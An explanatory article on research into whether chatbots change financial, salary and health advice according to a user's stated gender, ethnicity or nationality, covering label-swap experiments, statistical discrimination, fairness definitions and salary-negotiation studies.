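# Chatbot advice that changes with the user's demographics while the stated goals stay the same

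## Advice, stated goals and demographic cues

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can give different advice to people who make the same request but differ only in gender, ethnicity or nationality. Researchers have found such differences in advice about pay, investing and health.

In a hypothetical example, two users send a chatbot the same request, except that one begins "I am a man" and the other begins "I am a woman." Both continue, "I am 35, I earn $70,000 a year, and I have $20,000 to invest for a retirement thirty years away. I can sit through large losses without selling. How much should I put into stocks?" The chatbot recommends 80 percent to the man and 76 percent to the woman.

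The opening sentence of each request is a demographic cue, meaning anything in a conversation that states or implies the user's gender, ethnicity, nationality or similar group. The thirty years, the income and the tolerance for losses are the user's stated goals and constraints. The 80 or 76 percent is an equity share, the part of a person's savings held in stocks. A label swap is an experiment that sends the same request twice and changes only the cue.

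A four-point difference does not prove that the chatbot did anything wrong. Women live longer on average, and a longer retirement might affect how they should invest for it. A change in advice is legitimate tailoring if the user's goals, constraints or relevant circumstances justify it, and improper conditioning if a demographic cue causes it and nothing relevant to this user's decision justifies it. A label swap can show whether the cue changed the answer, but whether the change was justified has to be argued separately.

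### How many people ask

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give very different figures for the use of chatbots as advisers, mostly because they ask different questions.

Estimates of how many people use AI for advice vary most for money. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports a Gallup survey of 5,075 US adults in spring 2026, in which 18 percent of those who had looked for financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. Three-quarters of Americans had looked for guidance, so about 13 or 14 percent of all adults had used AI for it. Edward Jones, a financial services firm, commissioned the research, according to Georgia CEO's *More than Half of Americans Report Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain* (2026). Lloyds Banking Group's own index for 2025 found that 56 percent of UK adults used AI for their finances, according to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI*,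 but the index counts budgeting and general information about money as well as advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,000 US adults through the online platform Prolific and found that 48 percent had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months. People who fill in online surveys probably use chatbots more than the general public does.

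In a Harris Poll of 2,131 US adults in June 2026, 45 percent said they had used AI for career or work advice, and one in three had used it for questions about pay, according to the press release in Allwork.Space's *New Harris Poll And Ruth AI Study* (2026). Harris ran the poll with Ruth AI, which builds an AI career adviser for women and so has a commercial interest in the topic. ChatGPT users in the United States send nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings, according to OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation*.

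The health figures agree more closely. *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, found that 20 percent of US adults, or 42 percent of those who use chatbots, get medical advice from them. The center's primary funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts. A month later, Quinnipiac University's own poll, reported in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found 20 percent. The health research organisation KFF asks about "information" as well as advice and gets higher numbers. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32 percent of adults in its own tracking poll had turned to chatbots for health information in the past year. In a May 2026 poll that it also paid for, KFF (2026) found that 29 percent did so at least monthly, up from 17 percent in June 2024.

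Advice in the narrow sense of "what should I do?" is only a small part of chatbot traffic. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which uses Anthropic's own data, reports that about 6 percent of conversations with Claude were requests for personal guidance. Of these, 27 percent concerned health, 26 percent careers and 11 percent personal finance.

### Advice compared with decisions about people

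Much of the research on bias in AI concerns systems that decide who gets an opportunity, such as a job or a loan. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, argue that advice can also reproduce inequality by steering otherwise identical people toward different opportunities. Such differences in advice are harder to detect, because an employer usually holds the data needed to compare what it offers men and women, whereas a job candidate never sees the advice that an identical candidate of the other sex received.

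Advice is also judged by a different standard from lending. A lender pursues its own purposes, and its fairness depends on how it treats applicants relative to one another. An adviser should serve the purposes of the person asking, and people want different things, so giving everyone the same answer would be a poor aim. This is why it matters so much whether the user has stated a goal. Bad advice also does harm only if someone follows it, and Born and colleagues and Choukhmane and colleagues measured what models recommend, not what users then did.

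### How a label swap works

A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time because the model picks its words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. If one version of a request gets an answer of 80 percent and another gets 76 percent, the difference could be noise. Researchers therefore send each version many times, in new conversations with no memory of earlier ones, and compare the averages.

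Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked models what salary a user should request for a junior or senior specialist job in Denver, in one of five fields. They repeated each combination of identity, field and seniority 30 times and told the model to reply with only a dollar figure. This format makes the answers easy to average but omits the reasons and caveats that an ordinary user would read. Born and colleagues first made 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, and had to extract and classify some 139,000 mentions of employment terms from the answers. They then made 80,000 requests in a fixed format, in which the model named a salary and ranked 25 terms such as parental leave and stock options.

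A significance test estimates how often random variation would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the cue had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant when that probability, the p-value, is below 5 percent. For the salary figures, Sorokovikova and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the answers to both versions together and checks whether one version's answers tend to rank higher. Because the test uses ranks, a few extreme answers have little effect on the result.

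When a study compares many pairs at a 5 percent threshold, about one comparison in twenty will look significant even if the cue never matters. In a separate experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues assigned models identities such as male, female, Asian or refugee, gave them multiple-choice exam questions, and made 720 comparisons between the scores. Chance alone might have produced about 36 significant differences, but they found five. Two remained after the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons in its group. In the salary experiment, 111 of 400 pairs differed significantly, while an uncorrected 5 percent threshold would yield about 20 by chance. Chance cannot explain the overall pattern in the salary results, though it may well explain a few of the individual differences.

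### Significance and size

A statistically significant gap can be small. In the $20,000 example, if the answers to each version scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error of the gap is 5 × √(2/n) points, where n is the number of runs per version. The standard error is the typical error in measuring the gap.

| True gap in equity share | Runs per version | Standard error | Does the test detect the gap? | Money moved |
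|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 30 | 1.3 points | Rarely | $100 |
| 0.5 points | 10,000 | 0.07 points | Practically always | $100 |
| 5 points | 5 | 3.2 points | Less than half the time | $1,000 |

Researchers choose the number of runs and can easily add more. With enough runs, almost any gap becomes statistically significant, and even a trivial difference in dollars can have a tiny p-value. Researchers should therefore report the size of the gap separately, in dollars, percentage points or Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation (0.1 in the first two rows, 1 in the third). In Born and colleagues' larger experiment, the salary gap between men and women met the same strict significance threshold in all four models, but ranged from $1,594 in one model to $15,915 in another.

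Small gaps can be harmful. Later raises are often a percentage of current pay, so the loss from a slightly lower starting salary can grow each year, and a slight tilt in advice reaches a great many users. A p-value doesn't show whether a gap has such effects. Repeating a test also doesn't make its finding more general, because ten thousand runs of one wording give a very exact figure only for that wording, and a differently phrased question might produce another.

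### Explicit and implicit cues

An explicit cue such as "I am a woman" allows the cleanest experiment, since nothing else in the request changes, but many people never write one. When Choukhmane and colleagues had survey respondents write their own money questions, 83 percent of the prompts did not explicitly reveal the writer's gender, even through a word like "mother" or "wife".

Implicit cues include first names, pronouns, dialect and whatever the user said earlier. They matter more as chatbots acquire memory. Sorokovikova and colleagues cite a ChatGPT feature, announced in April 2025, that draws on the user's past conversations, so a model may already have the user's gender when the user asks about salary. Implicit cues are hard to study because they usually suggest more than one trait. A name can suggest race, age and social class as well as gender. Born and colleagues used several male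 and several female names, all stereotypically White, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal study identity cues in how people write, and they measure sensitivity separately from bias. A model is sensitive if its answers vary with the user's identity, and biased if they vary consistently in one direction. An average can hide sensitivity. If a model recommended more stocks to women than to men on half of all questions and fewer by the same amount on the other half, the average gap would be zero even though gender had changed every answer.

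In real use, men and women also ask different questions, which can lead to different advice. The author effect is the difference in advice that comes from what members of different groups write in their questions. The label effect is the difference that comes from attaching a demographic label to an otherwise identical question. Swapping labels measures only the label effect. Choukhmane and colleagues found both effects for gender in recommended equity shares. They found almost no label effect for race, but they caution against reading much into that result. Developers often train models not to treat people differently by race, and these safeguards should catch a sentence such as "I am Black." They might not catch a name or a dialect.

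### Proposed causes

Researchers have put forward three explanations for label effects. They overlap, and the experiments so far do not separate them.

One possible explanation is associations in the training text. Models learn from writing in which women often earn less than men and stereotypes about women and risk are common. The word "woman" may lower the figure a model recommends without the model inferring anything about what this user wants.

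The model may instead be inferring something the user left out. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that it could treat gender as a signal of risk preferences or job security. Born and colleagues consider the same idea for working conditions, since women may on average value flexible hours more than men do, but they argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. A human adviser could ask the user for the missing information. In *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026), Morga quotes the financial planner Bobbi Rebell's complaint about AI: "It doesn't really know your life; it's not asking you all the questions."

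The remaining explanation is that models learn to give advice people approve of. Developers train models further on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters like advice that fits their expectations of men and women, this training will reward it. Born and colleagues had 500 US adults rate how strongly each employment term suggests a breadwinner or a caregiver. The ratings closely tracked which terms the models favoured for men and which for women. They read this as a hint that models tailor advice to anticipated approval, but concede that their design cannot establish it. Training on text written by the same society would produce the same correlation, even without training on ratings.

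If the model is guessing missing facts about the user, supplying those facts should close the gap in advice. Foltyn and Olsson (2026) changed only "man" to "woman" in investment questions to 33 models, and found that more information about the investor shrank the gap but did not eliminate it. This is consistent with guessing explaining part of the gap. It is weak evidence, though, because a longer description might also reduce the influence of a single word, and the remaining gap could reflect a guess about some fact that the description still omitted.

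Race labels had almost no effect on the advice. If safeguards are the reason, later training can suppress such effects, but that would not show where the gender effect begins. To trace its origin, Born and colleagues propose controlled changes to the training data, comparisons between copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and study of the model's internal workings. This matters to users because they can correct a model that guesses their goals by stating them, but a model that reproduces an association may keep doing so even after they have said exactly what they want.

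## When a demographic fact should change the advice

A user's gender, ethnicity or nationality can matter to a decision in three ways. It can affect the relevant facts, because some diseases are more common in one sex and some legal rights belong only to citizens. It can affect how other people treat the user, for instance if employers react worse to a woman who bargains hard than to a man who does the same. Or it can suggest aims the user hasn't stated, such as a preference for safe investments. All three can justify different advice, but each needs its own evidence. Asking users what they want can settle only what their aims are.

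### Facts, reactions and aims

The case for different advice is strongest where group membership changes the facts. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from American law. The draft applies only to men. A clothing shop that bans headwear can stop an interviewee from wearing a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer to such questions would misinform some of them.

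One argument against changing advice based on a user's demographic group is that the group label often stands in for a more specific fact. People need cervical screening because they have a cervix, and the right to work in a country depends on citizenship or a visa, which a surname or an accent doesn't reveal. Clinical guidelines sometimes differ by sex or ancestry, but a difference that matters for one question may not matter for another. For example, a sex difference in heart disease risk is no reason to give a woman different advice about her rent budget.

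The decision is harder when a demographic fact matters because of how other people react to it. If the adviser ignores a likely penalty, the user bears it. But advice that allows for prejudice also helps perpetuate it. If advisers tell every woman to ask for less, employers will go on seeing women ask for less. Before changing the advice, the adviser also needs to know that the penalty exists in the user's line of work and is large enough to change the best choice.

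A user who writes one line leaves out almost everything, so an adviser has to guess at unstated aims. A guess based on an accurate group average will be right slightly more often than one that ignores the group. Born and colleagues object that workplace norms, expected caring duties and the career penalty for flexible work all shape what women say they want. They cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms became more similar once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. A model that assumes each new user fits today's averages may help preserve the conditions that produced them.

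### Screening off

Suppose an adviser wants to recommend whatever will benefit the user most. Write g for the user's stated goals, c for their constraints and circumstances, and d for their demographic group. Let θ stand for everything still unknown that affects how an option turns out, including medical facts, other people's reactions and aims the user hasn't mentioned. If U(a, θ) is the benefit of option a, judged by the user's own aims, the best advice is

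a*(g, c, d) = the option a that maximises E[U(a, θ) | g, c, d]

where E means the expected value given what the adviser knows. The group d enters only through the adviser's beliefs about θ. Goals and circumstances screen off the group if

P(θ | g, c, d) = P(θ | g, c) for every group d

This means that once the adviser knows the user's goals and circumstances, learning their demographic group does not change any belief relevant to the advice. Every option then has the same expected benefit for a man and a woman who have given the same information, so the best option does not depend on d. If two options tie, an adviser could recommend one to men and the other to women without lowering anyone's expected benefit, but would have no relevant reason to do so.

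A demographic fact can be informative without changing the best advice. If a disease affects 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women, and a test for it is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1 percent, both men and women should take it.

In the earlier $20,000 example, the two requests include most of what an adviser would otherwise have to guess, but not how long each user will live. Women live longer on average, and a longer retirement is usually a reason to hold more stocks, because the money has to keep growing for longer. The chatbot recommended fewer stocks to the woman, so longevity doesn't explain the gap. If both users had said that the money must last until they are 95, life expectancy would mostly have stopped being a reason to advise them differently.

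### When the user's statement is imprecise

People describe themselves imperfectly. Someone who reports a high tolerance for risk may sell in a panic when prices fall, so an adviser might reasonably give some weight to a group average even after the user has answered. The economics of statistical discrimination has a formula for how much weight. The economist Edmund Phelps proposed the model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set it out and criticised it. In their version an employer wants to know a worker's true skill but sees only a test score, which equals the true skill plus a random error. The best estimate is

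estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

reliability = variance of true skill ÷ (variance of true skill + variance of error)

A perfectly reliable score makes the group mean irrelevant, and a worthless score leaves the employer with nothing else.

The same formula works for risk tolerance on a scale from 0 to 10. In an invented example, the true average is 6.0 for men and 5.5 for women, the variance within each group is 4, and the variance of the error in a user's own answer is 1. Reliability is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If a man and a woman both answer 7, the estimate for the man is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 6.8, and for the woman 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 6.7.

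| What the adviser knows | Reliability | Estimate for the man | Estimate for the woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Gender and one answer of 7 | 0.80 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Gender and four separate answers averaging 7 | 0.94 | 6.94 | 6.91 | 0.03 |

One answer reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.1, and four answers with independent errors reduce it to 0.03. More information keeps shrinking the gap, so a very small remaining difference is compatible with a rational adviser who is still slightly unsure about the user.

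A large remaining difference is another matter. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives

remaining gap = (1 − reliability) × original gap

This lets us calculate how unreliable the user's answer would have to be to justify the remaining gap. Suppose a chatbot's recommended equity shares for men and women differ by 4.5 points when the request omits risk tolerance and by 4 points when it includes it. Eight-ninths of the gap remains, so the reliability of the answer would have to be one-ninth. The error variance would then be eight times the real variance between people, which would make the question hardly worth asking.

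A second check is how strongly the model responds to the user's stated risk tolerance. The formula multiplies the user's answer by its reliability, so a model that treats the answer as nearly worthless should barely respond to it. If the chatbot raises the equity share sharply whenever a user reports a higher tolerance, it is treating the answer as informative, and the answer's unreliability cannot justify the gap in advice between demographic groups. A gap that stays near its old size after users give full information is therefore not a rational inference about their aims.

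### What the test assumes

The test applies only to guesses about the user's goals. If a gap comes from a law, a disease risk or an employer's likely reaction, stating a goal won't necessarily shrink it. The user must also have supplied the facts the model was guessing. For example, a model that advises women to hold a smaller share of their investments in stocks because it assumes their jobs are less secure may keep doing so after they state their risk tolerance.

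The formula also assumes that tolerance and errors follow normal distributions, and the test assumes that advice moves in proportion to the estimate. Real advice often comes in steps. If a chatbot offers only a 70 percent or an 80 percent portfolio, people with estimates of 6.7 and 6.8 could get the same one, or they could fall on opposite sides of a cutoff and get portfolios ten points apart. Averaging over many profiles reduces this problem, since few are near a cutoff.

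Reliability may differ between groups, and economists have disagreed about which group's scores are more reliable. Phelps assumed that test scores were more reliable for Black workers than for White workers. Aigner and Cain thought this implausible, noting that a college admissions test had predicted grades less reliably for Black students. Unequal reliability can produce a gap even between groups with the same average. If both averages are 6, and reliability is 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, an answer of 7 gives an estimate of 6.8 for a man and 6.6 for a woman. But an answer of 5 gives 5.2 for a man and 5.4 for a woman, so the gap reverses for cautious users. Unequal reliability alone therefore cannot explain why a model recommends fewer stocks to women at every level of stated tolerance.

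Errors may also be systematic. If men overstated their tolerance by half a point, the adviser should subtract half a point from a man's answer before applying the formula. The man's estimate in the example would then fall from 6.8 to 6.4, below the woman's. Anyone who defends a lasting gap on these grounds needs evidence of who exaggerates and by how much.

Aigner and Cain assume that employers know the true group averages. They argue that an employer who overrated White workers would overpay them and lose out to competitors. Chatbots face much weaker correction, because a user may not learn for decades how an investment turned out. A model could easily have absorbed an exaggerated stereotype. The test still works if it has, because the share of the gap that should remain depends on how reliable the answer is, not on the group averages.

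### Guessing on average and asking

The main objection, that accurate guesses help people, is correct, but the benefit can be very small. If women really are somewhat more cautious on average, an adviser who uses that fact will make smaller mistakes over many users than one who ignores it. In the invented example, with equal numbers of men and women, an adviser who guesses the overall average for everyone has a mean squared error of 4.06. Learning the user's gender lowers it to 4.00, a 1.5 percent improvement. Asking one question about risk tolerance instead lowers it to 0.80, an 80 percent improvement, and adding gender after that helps by only about 0.3 percent. Gender helps so little because men and women overlap heavily on this scale.

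The improvement goes to people who resemble their group's average, and people who differ from it get worse advice. A woman whose tolerance is really 7 gets bad advice from a guess of 5.5, and slightly better advice from a guess that ignores her gender.

Aigner and Cain ask whether a person's age or test score is that person's own characteristic, or whether it also places the person in a group of everyone with the same age or score. Their question is a problem for anyone who thinks relying on group averages is wrong in itself. Even an answer of 7 on a risk questionnaire is informative only because people who answer 7 tend to have something in common. So the objection to using gender can't simply be that it is statistical. A better objection is that the user chose the questionnaire answer, that it concerns the decision at hand, and that the user can correct it if the adviser misreads it. The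 user can't correct an assumption based on gender without knowing that the adviser has made it.

Asking also has drawbacks, since some users want a quick reply and some don't know how much risk they can bear. In those cases the adviser can offer more than one answer. Wang and colleagues describe a similar solution in Google Translate, which can give both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence whose pronoun has no gender. An investment chatbot could give one figure for someone who would sell after a large loss and another for someone who would wait, and let the user choose.

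Financial regulators mostly require advisers to ask about a customer's circumstances. *2111. Suitability*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, requires a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. Brokers must try to find out the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, investment experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. They may leave an item out only if they document why it is irrelevant. The list is open-ended and includes anything else the customer discloses, but it does not name sex, race or nationality. A separate federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, now covers recommendations to retail customers, and its text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, contains a nearly identical list. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin*, guidance from the federal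 securities regulator, adds marital status.

In the *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, marital status is relevant mainly because some of a client's assets may also belong to a partner. Age is relevant mostly because it affects how much risk the client will take and how long they will hold the investment. By that reasoning, age should lose most of its influence once a client has stated a time horizon and a risk tolerance, an example of screening off. The guidelines also cover automated advice, and firms cannot advise a client without the necessary information about them.

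Britain has recently allowed firms to offer suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics, under rules in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions*. Firms need not assess each person's suitability, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA near-final rules on new targeted support* (2025). They may make assumptions about a group only if these rest on evidence and do not materially affect whether the suggestion is suitable, according to *FCA's guidance on targeted support in consumer segment design consideration for firms*, a summary by the law firm TLT. An assumption that women want less risk would fail the second condition whenever it changed which investment was suitable.

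### Fairness definitions and label swaps

Computer scientists have developed formal definitions of fairness, mostly for decisions about people. The simplest forbids a system from using a protected attribute, such as race, at all. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can fail with a hypothetical example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race, even though it doesn't use race to set prices. Similarly, a chatbot that ignores the statement "I am a woman" could still change its advice based on the user's first name.

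Kusner and colleagues propose a stricter standard. A system is counterfactually fair if its output for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, a is its actual value, X is everything else observed about the person, and Ŷ(a′) is what the output would have been if the attribute had been a′ and everything it influences had changed with it.

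A label swap changes only the demographic label in a request. Kusner and colleagues instead consider what a woman would have been like as a man, perhaps with a higher salary or other goals, and therefore with a different question. They prove that a system is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the protected attribute doesn't affect. That would be a very strange restriction for an adviser, since gender may affect a user's income, savings and goals. A woman who earns $60,000 needs a budget for $60,000, even if she would have earned $70,000 as a man.

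*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) shows that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of outputs for every group. That may be a reasonable aim in lending, but in investment advice, a chatbot would have to recommend the same average share of stocks to men and women even if women asked for safer investments more often.

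Path-specific fairness fits advice better. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, start from a dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam don't consider it unfair for gender to affect admission through the choice of department, so they require only that the decision stay the same when gender changes along the unfair pathways. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) generalizes this definition, and counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every pathway counts as unfair.

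For advice, the relevant pathways run through what the user writes and through the label itself. The formulas in Chiappa and Gillam separate the two:

direct effect = advice for men's text labelled "woman" − advice for men's text labelled "man"

indirect effect = advice for women's text labelled "woman" − advice for men's text labelled "woman"

Suppose the average equity shares are 80 percent for men's text labelled "man", 77 percent for men's text labelled "woman", and 72 percent for women's text labelled "woman". Changing the label lowers the share by 3 points, which is the direct effect, or label effect. Changing the author lowers it by another 5, which is the indirect effect, or author effect. Together they make up the eight-point gap. An adviser who listens to users will produce an author effect whenever men and women want different things, so the label effect is the better place to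 look for improper conditioning.

The mathematics doesn't determine which pathways are fair. The pathway from the user's demographic label to the advice is legitimate for a question about the military draft. The pathway through the user's own words may also deserve suspicion, if women ask for less because they expect less. Even then, an adviser who overrode a clearly stated goal to compensate would be replacing one assumption about the user with another.

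### Models that ignore relevant differences

An adviser can also fail by treating everyone alike. Wang and colleagues use "difference awareness" to mean the ability to recognise relevant differences between groups. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks gave language models better scores for ignoring such differences. A model could do well on those tests and still give a user the wrong answer about whether the military draft applies to them.

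One study used 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which called for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. Some questions were descriptive, and their answers depended on facts or law. Others were normative, such as whether an occupation should try to recruit more Black Americans, and their answers depended on a stated value. People can reject that value without disputing any fact.

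Wang and colleagues scored the models on DiffAware, which measures how often a model picks the right group when a question calls for a distinction, and CtxtAware, which measures whether it makes distinctions only where it should. If a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, its DiffAware score is 0.6. If it also singles out a group on 200 of 1,000 questions that call for equal treatment, its CtxtAware score is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75. In tests of ten models in late 2024, the two that looked fairest on older benchmarks rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure.

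Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware. Models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer when told to avoid bias. A blanket instruction about gender can therefore remove justified differences along with unjustified ones. By contrast, prompts that encouraged more distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognise relevant differences between groups but default to treating groups equally because it is easier. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether group membership should matter and then answer the question. This two-step method had the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, even though one of the methods it was compared with used worked examples from the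 same test.

The first step, judging whether group membership matters, is close to the question an adviser should ask about screening off, but the models handled it crudely. Half the questions in each test called for a distinction between groups, yet GPT-5.6 Luna judged that group membership mattered in 97 percent of questions about recruitment to occupations and 11 percent of those about cultural appropriation. It seems to have applied one rule to each topic instead of judging each case. In two of the four tests, supplying the correct judgment at the first step made little difference to the final answers.

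These experiments are limited evidence about advice because they used multiple-choice questions about groups, many specific to the United States, rather than requests from users with their own goals. Wang and colleagues left out medical reasons for treating groups differently, and Zhang and colleagues tested only the normative questions, where the right answer depends on accepting the benchmark's values.

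### The case of hard bargaining

Salary negotiation is a good test of these criteria because giving women different advice might benefit them. If employers penalise women who bargain hard, an effect often called backlash, whether that justifies advising them to ask for less depends on the size of the penalty.

In another invented example, a user has a job offer of $100,000. Asking for $110,000 gains the user $7,000 on average, and asking for $120,000 gains $12,000. If the employer takes the request badly, the user loses $40,000.

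| User | Risk of a bad reaction to each request | Expected gain from asking for $110,000 | Expected gain from asking for $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2% and 5% | $6,200 | $10,000 |
| Woman, moderate backlash | 4% and 10% | $5,400 | $8,000 |
| Woman, severe backlash | 4% and 20% | $5,400 | $4,000 |

With moderate backlash, the woman's risk is twice the man's, but she should still ask for $120,000. The lower request is better only if the higher one carries a risk above 16.5 percent. The adviser therefore needs evidence that backlash exists and a rough idea of its size for this kind of job and request before suggesting a lower target.

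Stating the user's goals won't show whether backlash explains a gap in salary advice, because a man and a woman who both want the highest possible pay may still face different reactions. The noisy-answer test therefore doesn't apply. An experimenter can instead state facts about the employer. If the request adds that the company has published a pay range up to $120,000 and has invited a counter-offer in writing, backlash should matter much less, and most of any gap it caused should disappear. Backlash is also a poor explanation for models ranking caregiving benefits higher for women. Childcare support isn't more valuable to a woman who has never mentioned children just because requests that fit a stereotype may well meet less resistance.

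Counterfactual fairness would rule out a lower target even if the backlash were real. Kusner and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which prejudiced employers turn away qualified people from one group, who then default on loans more often. The definition forbids a lender from relying on those defaults, which would punish borrowers for other people's prejudice. But an adviser, unlike a lender, is supposed to serve the user, who may lose a job offer if nobody warns her about the backlash.

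An adviser with good evidence that employers in this field penalise women who bargain should share it. Whether to accept a lower salary to avoid the penalty is a value judgement for the user to make, and some women will prefer to take the risk. A chatbot can give her the same market figure it would give a man, tell her about the risk, and suggest ways to reduce it.

If the chatbot quietly lowers the number it suggests, the user can't tell that it has made an allowance for prejudice, so she can't reject it. The lower number may also cost her money by itself. Born and colleagues point to decades of evidence that people's expectations before a negotiation affect how they bargain and what they get.

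## Salary experiments that change the user's identity and state no goals

Three research teams have asked chatbots what salary a job candidate should request, changing the candidate's identity but not the job. The models usually recommended higher salaries to men than to women, although *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* found the reverse with a different set of questions. None of the candidates said whether they cared most about pay, security or free time, so the experiments can't show whether the models were inferring what the candidate wanted or repeating a stereotype.

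### Pronouns, degrees and the two sides of a negotiation

Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, tested four versions of ChatGPT in June 2024 (two releases of GPT-3.5, plus GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), all now superseded. They asked what opening offer to make in a scenario where a recent graduate with two years of relevant internships is about to join Google in the San Francisco Bay Area as a program manager.

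Half the requests were written as if from the graduate, and most of these included a sentence such as "My pronouns are she/her." The other half were written as if from the hiring manager, who referred to the graduate as "he", "she", "they" or "the candidate". All the requests included an instruction to reply with only a dollar figure. Geiger and colleagues also varied the graduate's university and major, and sent each of the 7,600 resulting prompts to each version of the model 13 times. The 395,200 queries cost $107.60, so almost anyone could repeat such a test on newer models.

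When the graduate asked, all four versions recommended more for "he/him" than for "she/her", by about $1,000 on average, or 1 percent of the salary. When the hiring manager asked, no version showed a statistically significant difference between "he" and "she". The significance threshold was unusually strict and could have missed a penalty for women, but the two newest versions showed no consistent penalty on average. GPT-4 Turbo recommended offering men $132 more, and GPT-4o recommended offering women $551 more.

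Other changes to the request had much larger effects than the graduate's pronouns.

| Change to the request | Average change in the recommended salary |
|---|---|
| The graduate's pronouns are she/her, not he/him | about −$1,000 |
| The hiring manager asks, not the graduate | −$4,321 to −$22,907, depending on the version |
| The graduate uses GPT-3.5 (January 2024), not GPT-4o | −$30,426 |
| The degree is in history, compared with no stated major | −$12,558 |
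| The degree is in computer science, compared with no stated major | +$5,991 |
| The degree is from Harvard, compared with no stated university | +$7,100 |
| The degree is from Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, compared with no stated university | +$1,397 |

The gap between the two sides of the negotiation is at least partly legitimate tailoring. A graduate wants a high salary and a hiring manager usually wants to pay less, so the user's role is evidence of the user's aims. In GPT-4o this gap was $22,357, nearly 28 times the $809 gap between "he/him" and "she/her". The pronoun gap, though much smaller, lacks this justification, because a graduate's gender isn't comparable evidence of how much money she wants.

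The differences between versions also affected users directly. At the time, ChatGPT moved free users from GPT-4o to GPT-3.5 once they had sent about ten messages in three hours. A man who had used up his allowance would have received a far lower figure than a woman who hadn't. (The paper's text gives smaller differences between versions than its tables do, but the figures in the tables agree with one another.)

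Pay differences by university and major are harder to judge. Employers pay more for some degrees, but the prompt described a graduate who already had the job and whose project required expertise in their own subject. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether such differences are fair. The higher pay suggested for Hogwarts graduates, however, can't reflect a real labour market, because the school is fictional.

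The name of a college can also suggest a user's race. Naming one of the six historically Black colleges in the test lowered the recommended salary by about $2,500 on average in the oldest version of ChatGPT, but raised it by about $400 in GPT-4 Turbo. The older model may have been responding to prestige rather than race, because it also lowered the figure by $2,264 for Louisiana Tech and $2,692 for Eastern Michigan, which are not historically Black and rank low in national tables.

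Even the sentence "My pronouns are she/her" signals more than gender. GPT-4o recommended $1,452 more with "he/him" and $644 more with "she/her" than when the request stated no pronouns. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 recommended $3,936 more with "they/them", the largest pronoun effect in the study. People who state their pronouns may differ in age, politics or profession from people who don't, and a model could react to those differences too. Comparing "he/him" with "she/her" avoids most of this problem, since both requests state pronouns.

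### Sex, ethnicity and migrant status

Sorokovikova and colleagues tested a wider range of identities in the Denver experiment described earlier. The user was male or female; Asian, Black, Hispanic or White; or an expatriate, a migrant or a refugee. The jobs were in business administration, engineering, law, medicine and the social sciences. The researchers chose Denver because it has many kinds of employers, whereas the technology industry inflates salaries in the San Francisco area.

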